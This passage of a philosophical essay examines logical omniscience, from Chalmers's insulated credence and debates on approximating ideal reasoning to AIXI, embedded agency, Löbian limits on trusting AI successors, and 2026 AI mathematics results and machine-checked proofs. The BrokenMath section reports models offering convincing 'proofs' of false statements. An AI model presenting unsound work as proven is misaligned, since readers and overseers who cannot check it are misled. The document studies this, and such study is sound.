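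The insulation has to be thorough. Suppose Achilles believes he has taken a pill that makes all his mathematical beliefs false, and he notices that he believes Fermat's last theorem. He would infer that the theorem is false. To prevent this, Chalmers stipulates that in the insulated mode Achilles cannot observe his own mind, or perceive anything, since he might work out what he believes by watching what he does.

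John's insulated credence that 57 + 65 = 122 is 1, even on the supposition that he has taken the drug. Chalmers needs this result for his thesis that the basic truths about the world, PQTI, settle all the others. PQTI implies that some people are unreliable at arithmetic. If one of them supposed PQTI, she would have to suppose that she was unreliable, and so should not be confident of any sum. The truths of arithmetic would then not follow for her by ordinary rational credence, but insulated credence avoids this problem. The drug is less of a threat to apriority, because the sum still has a proof that does not rest on experience, although John may not be in a position to rely on it. Chalmers's definition of ideal conceivability is similarly safe, because it requires a justification that no better reasoning could defeat, and learning about a drug is not better reasoning.

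Chalmers observes that theorists usually have something like insulated credence in mind. Otherwise every result about rational credence would need a small correction for the chance that the reasoner's thinking was impaired. This is a good reason to use the idealisation, but the idealisation narrows what "ideally rational" means. An insulated reasoner is certain of all logical truths only because the definition excludes one kind of evidence, and Chalmers grants that ignoring such evidence is in one sense irrational.

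### Getting closer to the ideal

People who can't be logically omniscient might still try to come as close as they can. Julia Staffel defends a version of this idea in *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019). She argues that less incoherent credences bring more of the benefits of full coherence, such as accuracy and protection against sure losses, provided that people approach coherence in the right way. This condition matters because someone can become more like an ideal reasoner in one respect but less like one overall.

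Smithies describes someone with a mixed list of 50 theorems and the negations of 50 other theorems, all so complicated that she can do no better than chance at telling which are which. She gives each a credence of 0.5. The ideal credences are 1 for the theorems and 0 for the negations, so each squared error is 0.25 and the 100 squared errors add up to 25.

An ideal reasoner has no middling credences here. Suppose the non-ideal reasoner tries to imitate this by guessing which sentences are theorems, giving those a credence of 0.9 and the others 0.1. On average, half her guesses are right. The 50 right guesses add 50 × 0.01 = 0.5 to the total, and the 50 wrong ones add 50 × 0.81 = 40.5. Her credences are more decisive, as an ideal reasoner's would be, but the total has risen from 25 to 41.

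With luck she could get every sentence right, and the total would fall to 1. Smithies denies that this would make her more rational, because she would still be guessing. He proposes measuring closeness to the ideal by the quality of the reasoning behind a person's credences instead of by the credences themselves. He compares her to Gary Watson's example of a squash player who has just suffered a humiliating defeat. Ideally the player would shake his opponent's hand, but he is so angry that he might hit his opponent if he went near him, so the most reasonable thing he can do is leave the court.

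Carr also doubts that the second-best credences are always those nearest to the best. She describes views such as Staffel's as ranking credences by their distance from the ideal. On such a ranking, a set of credences improves if at least one moves closer to the ideal and none moves further away. Suppose Alice has a credence of 0.5 in both a theorem she can't prove and its negation, then raises her credence in the theorem to 0.9 on a whim. This counts as an improvement, since the total squared error falls from 0.5 to 0.26. But her two credences now add up to 1.4, which exposes her to a sure loss that she could have foreseen.

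Approximating the ideal is therefore good advice about faults that a person can detect, such as this one, but poor advice about theorems she cannot prove. To find out how far her credences are from the ideal, she would have to know which sentences are theorems, and if she knew that, she would not need to approximate.

### Judging propositions and judging people

A natural way to reconcile the two sides is to say they evaluate different things. Smithies asks which propositions have justification, whereas Harman and Dogramaci ask how people should manage their beliefs. On this reading, arithmetic conclusively supports the truth about the last digit, and Alice reasons well in giving the factor statement a credence of 1/4. Dogramaci cites a similar distinction from Miriam Schoenfield, between what a person's evidence supports and what she ought to believe. He regards it as partly a matter of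 terminology whether everyone has "propositional justification" for every logical truth.

Distinguishing support from good reasoning removes much of the apparent conflict, including the conflict over clutter. The sentence "birds fly or the moon is cheese" can have excellent support even if nobody has to believe it. Chalmers suggests a similar division for John, on which a proof would give John a warrant for certainty even though a lower credence was rational for him. But Chalmers does not commit himself to this, and Christensen would reject it. Christensen thinks evidence of the drug takes away John's justification for certainty, whereas Smithies thinks it only stops him from using that justification. They disagree about support itself, so the distinction does not settle the matter.

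The two sides also still disagree about whether perfect reasoners would believe everything that has conclusive support. Smithies says they would, and that Alice's credence therefore falls short of an ideal that applies to her. Dogramaci says that a person can follow every norm of rationality perfectly without considering most logical truths. The disagreement extends to truths that interest the reasoner. Alice cares about the last digit, but Dogramaci would still find no fault with her, because the answer is not a simple consequence of anything she knows.

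If support comes from the facts themselves, it may also be impossible to tell whether a proposition has it. Smithies's view, extended beyond logic, implies that people have conclusive justification for believing any mathematical truth that ideal a priori reasoning could conclusively establish. Nobody knows whether such reasoning could establish the continuum hypothesis or its negation. So on this view, nobody knows whether people already have conclusive justification for believing one of them, and a set theorist who suspends judgement can't find out whether she is falling short of the ideal.

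## What logical omniscience changes in reasoning about advanced AI

Much of the theory of artificial intelligence starts from an agent with no computational limits, usually modelled as an expected-utility maximiser. Unlike Alice with her bet, this agent never has to decide whether a calculation is worth the effort, because its probabilities already reflect every consequence of what it knows. Anyone who uses this model to predict how a very capable AI system will behave is assuming logical omniscience, at least as an approximation.

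### AIXI

The most fully worked-out ideal agent is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI acts, receives an observation and a numerical reward, and acts again. It starts without knowing anything about its world. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that could be producing its observations and rewards, and it chooses each action in three steps:

1. It discards every program whose output conflicts with what it has observed so far.
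2. It gives each remaining program q a weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits, so shorter programs count for more.
3. It takes the action a with the highest value of Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × V(q, a). Here V(q, a) is the total reward AIXI would collect if q ran the world and AIXI took action a now and kept choosing by the same rule.

Suppose only two programs fit the observations, one 10 bits long and the other 13. The shorter has eight times the weight, so AIXI assigns it a probability of 8/9. If the shorter program is right, pressing the left button gives a reward of 1 and pressing the right gives 0. If the longer one is right, the left gives 0 and the right gives 10. If the game ends after one press, the expected reward is 8/9 for the left button and 10/9 for the right, so AIXI presses the right.

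AIXI has no limit on computation. Suppose it has seen a long series of bets on the last digits of prime factors, all paid out correctly. One short program that fits this record factors each number by trial division and pays accordingly. That program would take far longer than the age of the universe to factor RSA-2048, but AIXI penalizes programs only for their length, so it would expect the correct payout on a bet about that number.

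No computer can run AIXI, because it would have to determine whether each program will ever produce more output. Hutter also described a computable version that considers only programs up to a certain length and limits how long each can run per step. The amount of computation still doubles with every extra bit of allowed length. With a limit of 200 bits, about 25 characters of text, it would have to consider around 10^60 programs at every step.

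### Agents inside the world they reason about

Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls AIXI a "dualistic" agent because it stands outside its environment, like someone playing a video game, and only actions and observations pass between the two. A real AI system is embedded in its environment, smaller than it and made of the same kind of parts, so the system cannot contain a complete model of the world, and the world may contain copies of the system.

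The theorems showing that AIXI performs well do not apply when its environment contains another AIXI. AIXI's hypotheses cover only environments that are lower semicomputable, which means roughly that a program can approach their probabilities from below, though there may be no way to compute how close it is. As *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains, AIXI itself is not lower semicomputable. If two AIXIs play rock-paper-scissors, each one's environment contains the other, so neither has the true environment among its hypotheses. This does not prove that they would play badly.

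Alternatively, *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) models the environment as a universal computer that runs the agent as one of its programs. It measures what the agent can do by the algorithmic complexity of its behaviour, which is the length of the shortest program that would produce that behaviour. A million zeros have low complexity because a very short program can print them, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity.

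An embedded agent can also know too much about itself. Demski and Garrabrant discuss an agent that must choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. It knows its own program, which searches for proofs about what each choice would bring and then takes the bill with the higher proven payoff. Surprisingly, it may take the $5:

1. Let S be the statement "if I take the $5, I get 5, and if I take the $10, I get 0".
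2. Suppose the agent finds a proof of S. It then takes the $5 and gets 5. The second half of S is also true, because in logic an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false.
3. So if S is provable, S is true. The agent can prove this, since it knows its own program.
4. A theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955 states that if a theory proves "if S is provable, then S is true", it also proves S.
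5. So S is provable. If the agent finds this proof before any other, it takes the $5.

The reasoning is valid at every step, and more computing power would not prevent the error. The agent goes wrong by treating "if I take the $10" as an ordinary logical conditional when it can prove that it won't take the $10. An agent that is still uncertain what it will do can compare the two bills sensibly. This is one reason to want a theory of logical uncertainty, such as logical induction.

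Demski and Garrabrant divide the subject into four problems. One is decision theory, and the others are how an agent can represent a world larger than itself, how it can delegate to a successor, and how it can keep its own parts from working against the whole.

### Trusting a more capable successor

The programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue could not have predicted the moves it made when it beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, because anyone who could do that could play as well as Deep Blue. The programmers could still expect it to play well. As Arbital's *Vingean reflection* puts it, they had good reason for the abstract belief that Deep Blue was "trying to win" and reasoning effectively to that end.

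*Vingean Reflection*, a 2015 Machine Intelligence Research Institute report by Fallenstein and Soares, asks how an AI system could reason reliably about future versions of itself that are far more intelligent. The name refers to the novelist Vernor Vinge, who wrote about the difficulty of imagining minds greater than one's own. A logically omniscient agent doesn't have this difficulty because it can work out everything a successor's program would do, whereas a bounded agent has to approve the successor without knowing its choices.

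The obvious method runs into Löb's theorem. Suppose an agent acts only when a theory T proves that the action is safe, and it is considering building a faster successor that follows the same rule. It could reason as follows:

1. The successor will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. Whatever T proves about safety is true.
3. So every action the successor takes will be safe.

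The argument covers all the successor's actions without naming any of them, as it must. But the agent has to prove line 2 in T, and line 2 is an instance of local reflection, a principle logicians add to a theory to extend it. By Löb's theorem, T can prove "if T proves that this action is safe, then it is safe" only for actions that T already proves safe. The agent would therefore need a separate safety proof for each action, which is the work it was building the successor to do.

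The agent could use a stronger theory that proves T trustworthy and give the successor T. That successor would need a still weaker theory for its own successor, and the agents would run out of theories after finitely many generations. Logical induction partly avoids this problem because its reasoner comes to treat its future credences as more reliable than its present ones without having to prove them correct. But it learns this trust from long experience, which an agent building its first much more capable successor lacks.

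In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes a more practical approach, in which a program may modify itself only if the modification comes with a proof. This makes it possible to prove properties of the whole system even as it changes. If the checker and the required property stay fixed, this approach avoids the obstacle because the system doesn't have to prove that its own proofs are trustworthy. But it also limits what the system can improve, since the checker can't change and someone has to state the desired property precisely, which is much easier for "never overwrites this file" than for "acts safely".

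### Whether greater capability brings a system closer to the ideal

Some researchers think idealised models will fit AI systems better as the systems improve. Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a system able to modify itself would tend to become an expected-utility maximiser, because inconsistent preferences waste resources. For example, someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each trade and end up with what they started with. A capable system should notice such losses and remove their cause. Idealised models can also be useful without predicting every detail. In the Deep Blue example, a weaker player who models the program as perfect will get many of its moves wrong but still correctly predict who wins.

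Elliott Thornley objects in *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023) that avoiding losses does not require maximising expected utility. Suppose an agent has no preference between a painting and a sculpture, nor between the painting plus a dollar and the sculpture. It might trade the painting and the dollar for the sculpture, then the sculpture for the painting alone, and so lose a dollar. But it could avoid that loss by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already given up. Its preferences would remain incomplete, so it would not be an expected-utility maximiser.

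Even if Omohundro is right about preferences, logical omniscience is a separate difficulty. An agent can remove an inconsistency only after finding it, and finding some inconsistencies takes more computation than any physical system has. A model of an ideal reasoner perfectly predicts a pocket calculator's answers when it adds eight-digit numbers, but the same model predicts that every AI system already knows the last digit of the smaller prime factor of RSA-2048. The model's accuracy therefore depends on the question, and a system can improve greatly without getting any closer to the ideal on the hardest questions.

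Current systems also fail in ways that an ideal reasoner, which needs no resources to think, could not. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, includes limited resources in his definition of an AI agent and lists runaway resource consumption among the recurring failures of deployed agents.

Engineers who design safeguards sometimes have reason to use the ideal anyway, because a safeguard that would hold against a logically omniscient adversary will also hold against a real one. But very few safeguards meet this test, and encryption fails it because an omniscient adversary could work out the key. Assuming that a system is ideal is riskier when engineers rely on it to behave well. An engineer who expects a system to carry out its instructions consistently, because inconsistency would be irrational, may overlook a conflict that the system has not detected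 either.

### What AI systems proved in 2026

An ideal reasoner would solve every problem that has a proof, so the 2026 results in mathematics give an unusually clear measure of how far AI systems are from that ideal. They nearly reached it on one test, FrontierMath Tier 4, which is Epoch AI's set of research-level problems whose answers the problem-setters already know. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reported that the best score was about 5% when the test came out in July 2025. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored about 98% on a corrected version of the test, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

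That same month, Epoch AI introduced a test of open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, on which Astra scored 3%. Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of these problems, selected 68 of the 652 that were still open (Adamczewski and Bloom, *FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). A system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports the first results, for five models that each had one attempt at each problem and had to stop after spending $300 or working for 72 hours. Astra disproved one conjecture and proved another, and the other four models solved none.

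Epoch AI also gave Astra further attempts, with larger budgets and varied setups, that did not count towards its score. Astra solved three more problems, bringing its total from two to five. Each of these solutions cost more than $300, and the most expensive cost $1,384. The total spending was over $220,000, about eleven times the roughly $20,000 spent on the benchmark run. Astra's 172 attempts on most of the remaining problems all failed.

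Spending more on the same model made less difference than the work others did over the next few weeks. Epoch AI's later page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, including solutions by people and systems outside Epoch. Many of them came from a collection that OpenAI released on 6 October. The two figures are not directly comparable, because outsiders did not have to work within Epoch's budget or produce a Lean proof. Even so, Astra's 172 failures did not mean that the remaining problems were out of reach, since some of them were solved within two months.

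### The status of the October proofs

The October collection contained 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* states that an unreleased model produced them, using the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation for an average result. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems and claimed full solutions for 63% of the 372 groups. That is roughly 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems posed. OpenAI chose the problems and has not published the failures, so the rate is weak evidence of how the model would do on a problem that someone else picked.

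About 42% of the main results came with a complete Lean proof. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after release because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* adds that the company revised 14 others. The proportion with Lean proofs was still about 42% in late November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), which quotes the mathematician Andrew Sutherland. He expects most of the results to be right or fixable but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

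An ideal reasoner would make no such errors, and it could tell whether any proof it found was correct. The model seems to have found a proof without being able to tell this. Its ability to do mathematics that had defeated specialists did not prevent it from getting a sign wrong.

### Consistency across related questions

Ideal reasoners are also consistent, and researchers can test a model's consistency even when nobody knows the right answers. Daniel Paleka and colleagues did so in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2025), using a version of the sure-loss argument. An automated system wrote questions about future events and combined them into logically related ones, for example by negating a question or joining two with "and". The researchers asked language models for a probability for each question separately, then calculated how much a trader could be certain of winning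 by betting against the answers. A model that gave each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning the same election would be certain to lose money if it bet at those odds.

The models' answers allowed such profits, and the more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. This supports Omohundro to some extent, since it suggests that consistency and capability improve together. But the test used only simple relations, so a forecaster could pass every check and still have inconsistent probabilities for statements whose connection takes a long proof to find.

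Ivo Petrov, Jasper Dekoninck and Martin Vechev tested a different failure in *BrokenMath* (2025), in which a model "proves" a false statement. They altered problems from 2025 mathematics competitions to make the statements false, had experts review the changes, and asked models for proofs. The best model, GPT-5, offered a "proof" of the false statement 29% of the time. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and newer models may do better. Still, a model that argues persuasively for an impossible statement does worse than one that merely fails to rule it out, and a human reader might accept the result.

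### What more computing can and cannot change

More computing power helps only with some of the questions that are out of reach solely because they are infeasible to answer. Astra found three of its Erdős solutions only when the budget rose above $300. But even a thousandfold increase in computing power would leave the factor statement infeasible by known methods.

Better methods can make some tasks feasible when more hardware cannot, and AI systems may find such methods. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that on 26 October OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This widely believed conjecture states, roughly, that the time needed to solve the hardest cases of a basic logic puzzle grows exponentially with the size of the puzzle. OpenAI released the argument so that experts could examine it. If the argument is correct, some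 tasks that theorists had classed as infeasible may be easier than they thought. It would not show that P equals NP, and it would have no immediate consequence for RSA-2048, since the best known factoring method already takes less than exponential time.

The halting problem is algorithmically undecidable, so no program can solve it, however powerful the computer. A more capable system can settle more individual cases, as researchers did for the five-state machines in the busy beaver problem, but it will always get some cases wrong or never answer them.

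Computing power also cannot derive a statement from axioms that leave it undecided. Epoch accepts a proof of an Erdős conjecture only if every axiom it uses is permitted. If those axioms leave one of the 68 conjectures undecided, no amount of computation will produce an acceptable proof, and a system that kept searching might never find out why. To settle such a conjecture, someone would have to justify a new axiom. A machine might propose one and argue for it well, but a proof checker could not determine whether the axiom is true.

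### Knowing a theorem because a machine proved it

Many people now believe theorems because one program found a proof and another verified it. These theorems are a priori by Chalmers's definition, since a being with enough patience could read any finite proof. It is harder to say whether the people who rely on the programs know the theorems a priori.

Saul Kripke argued in the lectures that became *Naming and Necessity* that if a computer reports that a number is prime, we know it a posteriori, because our belief rests on the laws of physics and how the machine is built. Someone who did the calculation could still know it a priori. Thomas Tymoczko developed the argument in "The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance" (1979). In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had proved that four colours are enough for any map, using about 1,200 hours of computer time to check a very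 long list of cases. Tymoczko held that a proof must be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through it and check it, and no one could survey the computer's part of Appel and Haken's proof. He concluded that mathematicians had accepted the result of an experiment and could know the theorem only a posteriori.

Tymoczko illustrated this with a story about Martian mathematicians. One of them, a genius named Simon, proves so many results that the others come to trust him completely and eventually accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. Tymoczko thought that appealing to a computer was a similar appeal to authority, but with better evidence that the authority was reliable.

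In "Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds" (1998), Tyler Burge replied that relying on a machine need not make knowledge empirical. A mathematician who reads a ten-page proof has to see the text and remember page 1 while reading page 10. Most philosophers would still say that her knowledge is a priori, because seeing and remembering give her access to the reasoning without being part of the justification. Burge extended this to information from others. He held that people are entitled to accept what an intelligible source presents as true unless they have reason to doubt it, without first needing evidence that the source is reliable. A computer's output can transmit the results of reasoning in the same way, so a person who relies on it can know a theorem a priori.

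A faulty chip could destroy the justification, and only experience can reveal one, but that possibility does not by itself make the knowledge empirical. Experience can also undermine ordinary calculation, as John found when he learned about the drug. If that made knowledge empirical, nobody would know even 57 + 65 = 122 a priori. The case for calling the knowledge empirical is stronger when it rests on the reasons people actually have. Many users trust a proof checker because it has a good record, experts have tested it, and it gives the same result on different computers. For them, that record seems to be part of the evidence, and they are closer to Kripke's case than to Burge's.

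Eamon Duede and Kevin Davey apply the debate to modern AI in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024). They agree with Burge about Appel and Haken, whose program automated steps that human mathematicians would take. A large neural network is different, because nobody can tell whether its output comes from anything like mathematical reasoning. People therefore can't get a priori knowledge from its output alone. But Duede and Davey argue that people can know a theorem a priori if a proof checker that automates human checking methods accepts the network's proof, even if the network is opaque and no human could survey the proof.

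This distinction is sensible, and the evidence from *BrokenMath* supports its first half. On their view, a reader cannot gain a priori knowledge from OpenAI's unformalised manuscripts until she or a suitable program checks the arguments. She can gain it from the Lean proofs, although some are far too long for anyone to survey. In an example from Epoch AI, an AI-generated disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture takes 18 pages as a paper and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because the Lean version had to derive a deep theorem that the paper could cite.

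People who rely on a checker must still trust some things. Epoch AI lists the Lean kernel (the small program that verifies each step), the tool that compares the proved statement with the original conjecture, and the isolated environment in which the check runs. It expects false acceptances to be extremely rare. The possibility of such errors justifies slight doubt about a particular result, much like Christensen's doubt about his own carefully checked proof, but it does not show that the justification for the result is empirical.

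A more common problem is that a checker certifies a formal statement, and someone has to confirm that it is the one people wanted to prove. For many Erdős problems the formal statement is short, and Bloom reviewed those that Epoch had formalised automatically. Confirming the match is much harder in mathematical physics. On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies modern particle physics, exists as a piece of rigorous mathematics, and a group of physicists later released the Lean code. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit argues that the code proves only a weak form of existence, which the official statement of the prize problem explicitly excludes. If he is right, the checker made no mistake, but people were wrong to think it had settled that part of the prize problem.

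The written proof may also differ from the one the checker accepted. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen compared the paper with its Lean version in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026). They found that the two bound certain quantities differently, and that the paper cites a result the Lean proof does not use at that point. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution. *Quantitative global regularity for Navier–Stokes equations with odd viscosity* (2026) states that its Lean proof follows the written argument at some steps and departs from it at others. In both cases, the Lean proof can justify a mathematician's belief in the theorem, but the checker's approval gives her no reason to believe any particular step in the paper. She would need those steps to understand why the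 theorem is true or to adapt the argument to another problem.

Some mathematicians think that knowledge requires more than a checker can supply. Melissa Lee, in an article that Superinteressante's *Matematicalipse”?* republished, describes mathematical truth as something that mathematicians establish by consensus, often slowly. But consensus is a poor test of whether someone knows a theorem. A mathematician who proves a result alone knows it before anyone else has read the proof, and a community can agree on a mistake. The independent group that advised OpenAI on the release called publication only a first step towards human understanding, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publica sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*. Tymoczko, who wanted proofs that people could go through for themselves, would have sympathised. A colleague of Lee's found one of his favourite problems among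 the October results and could not make sense of the paper. He may well know that the problem has a solution, if its Lean proof is sound and states the right theorem, while understanding no more about it than before.
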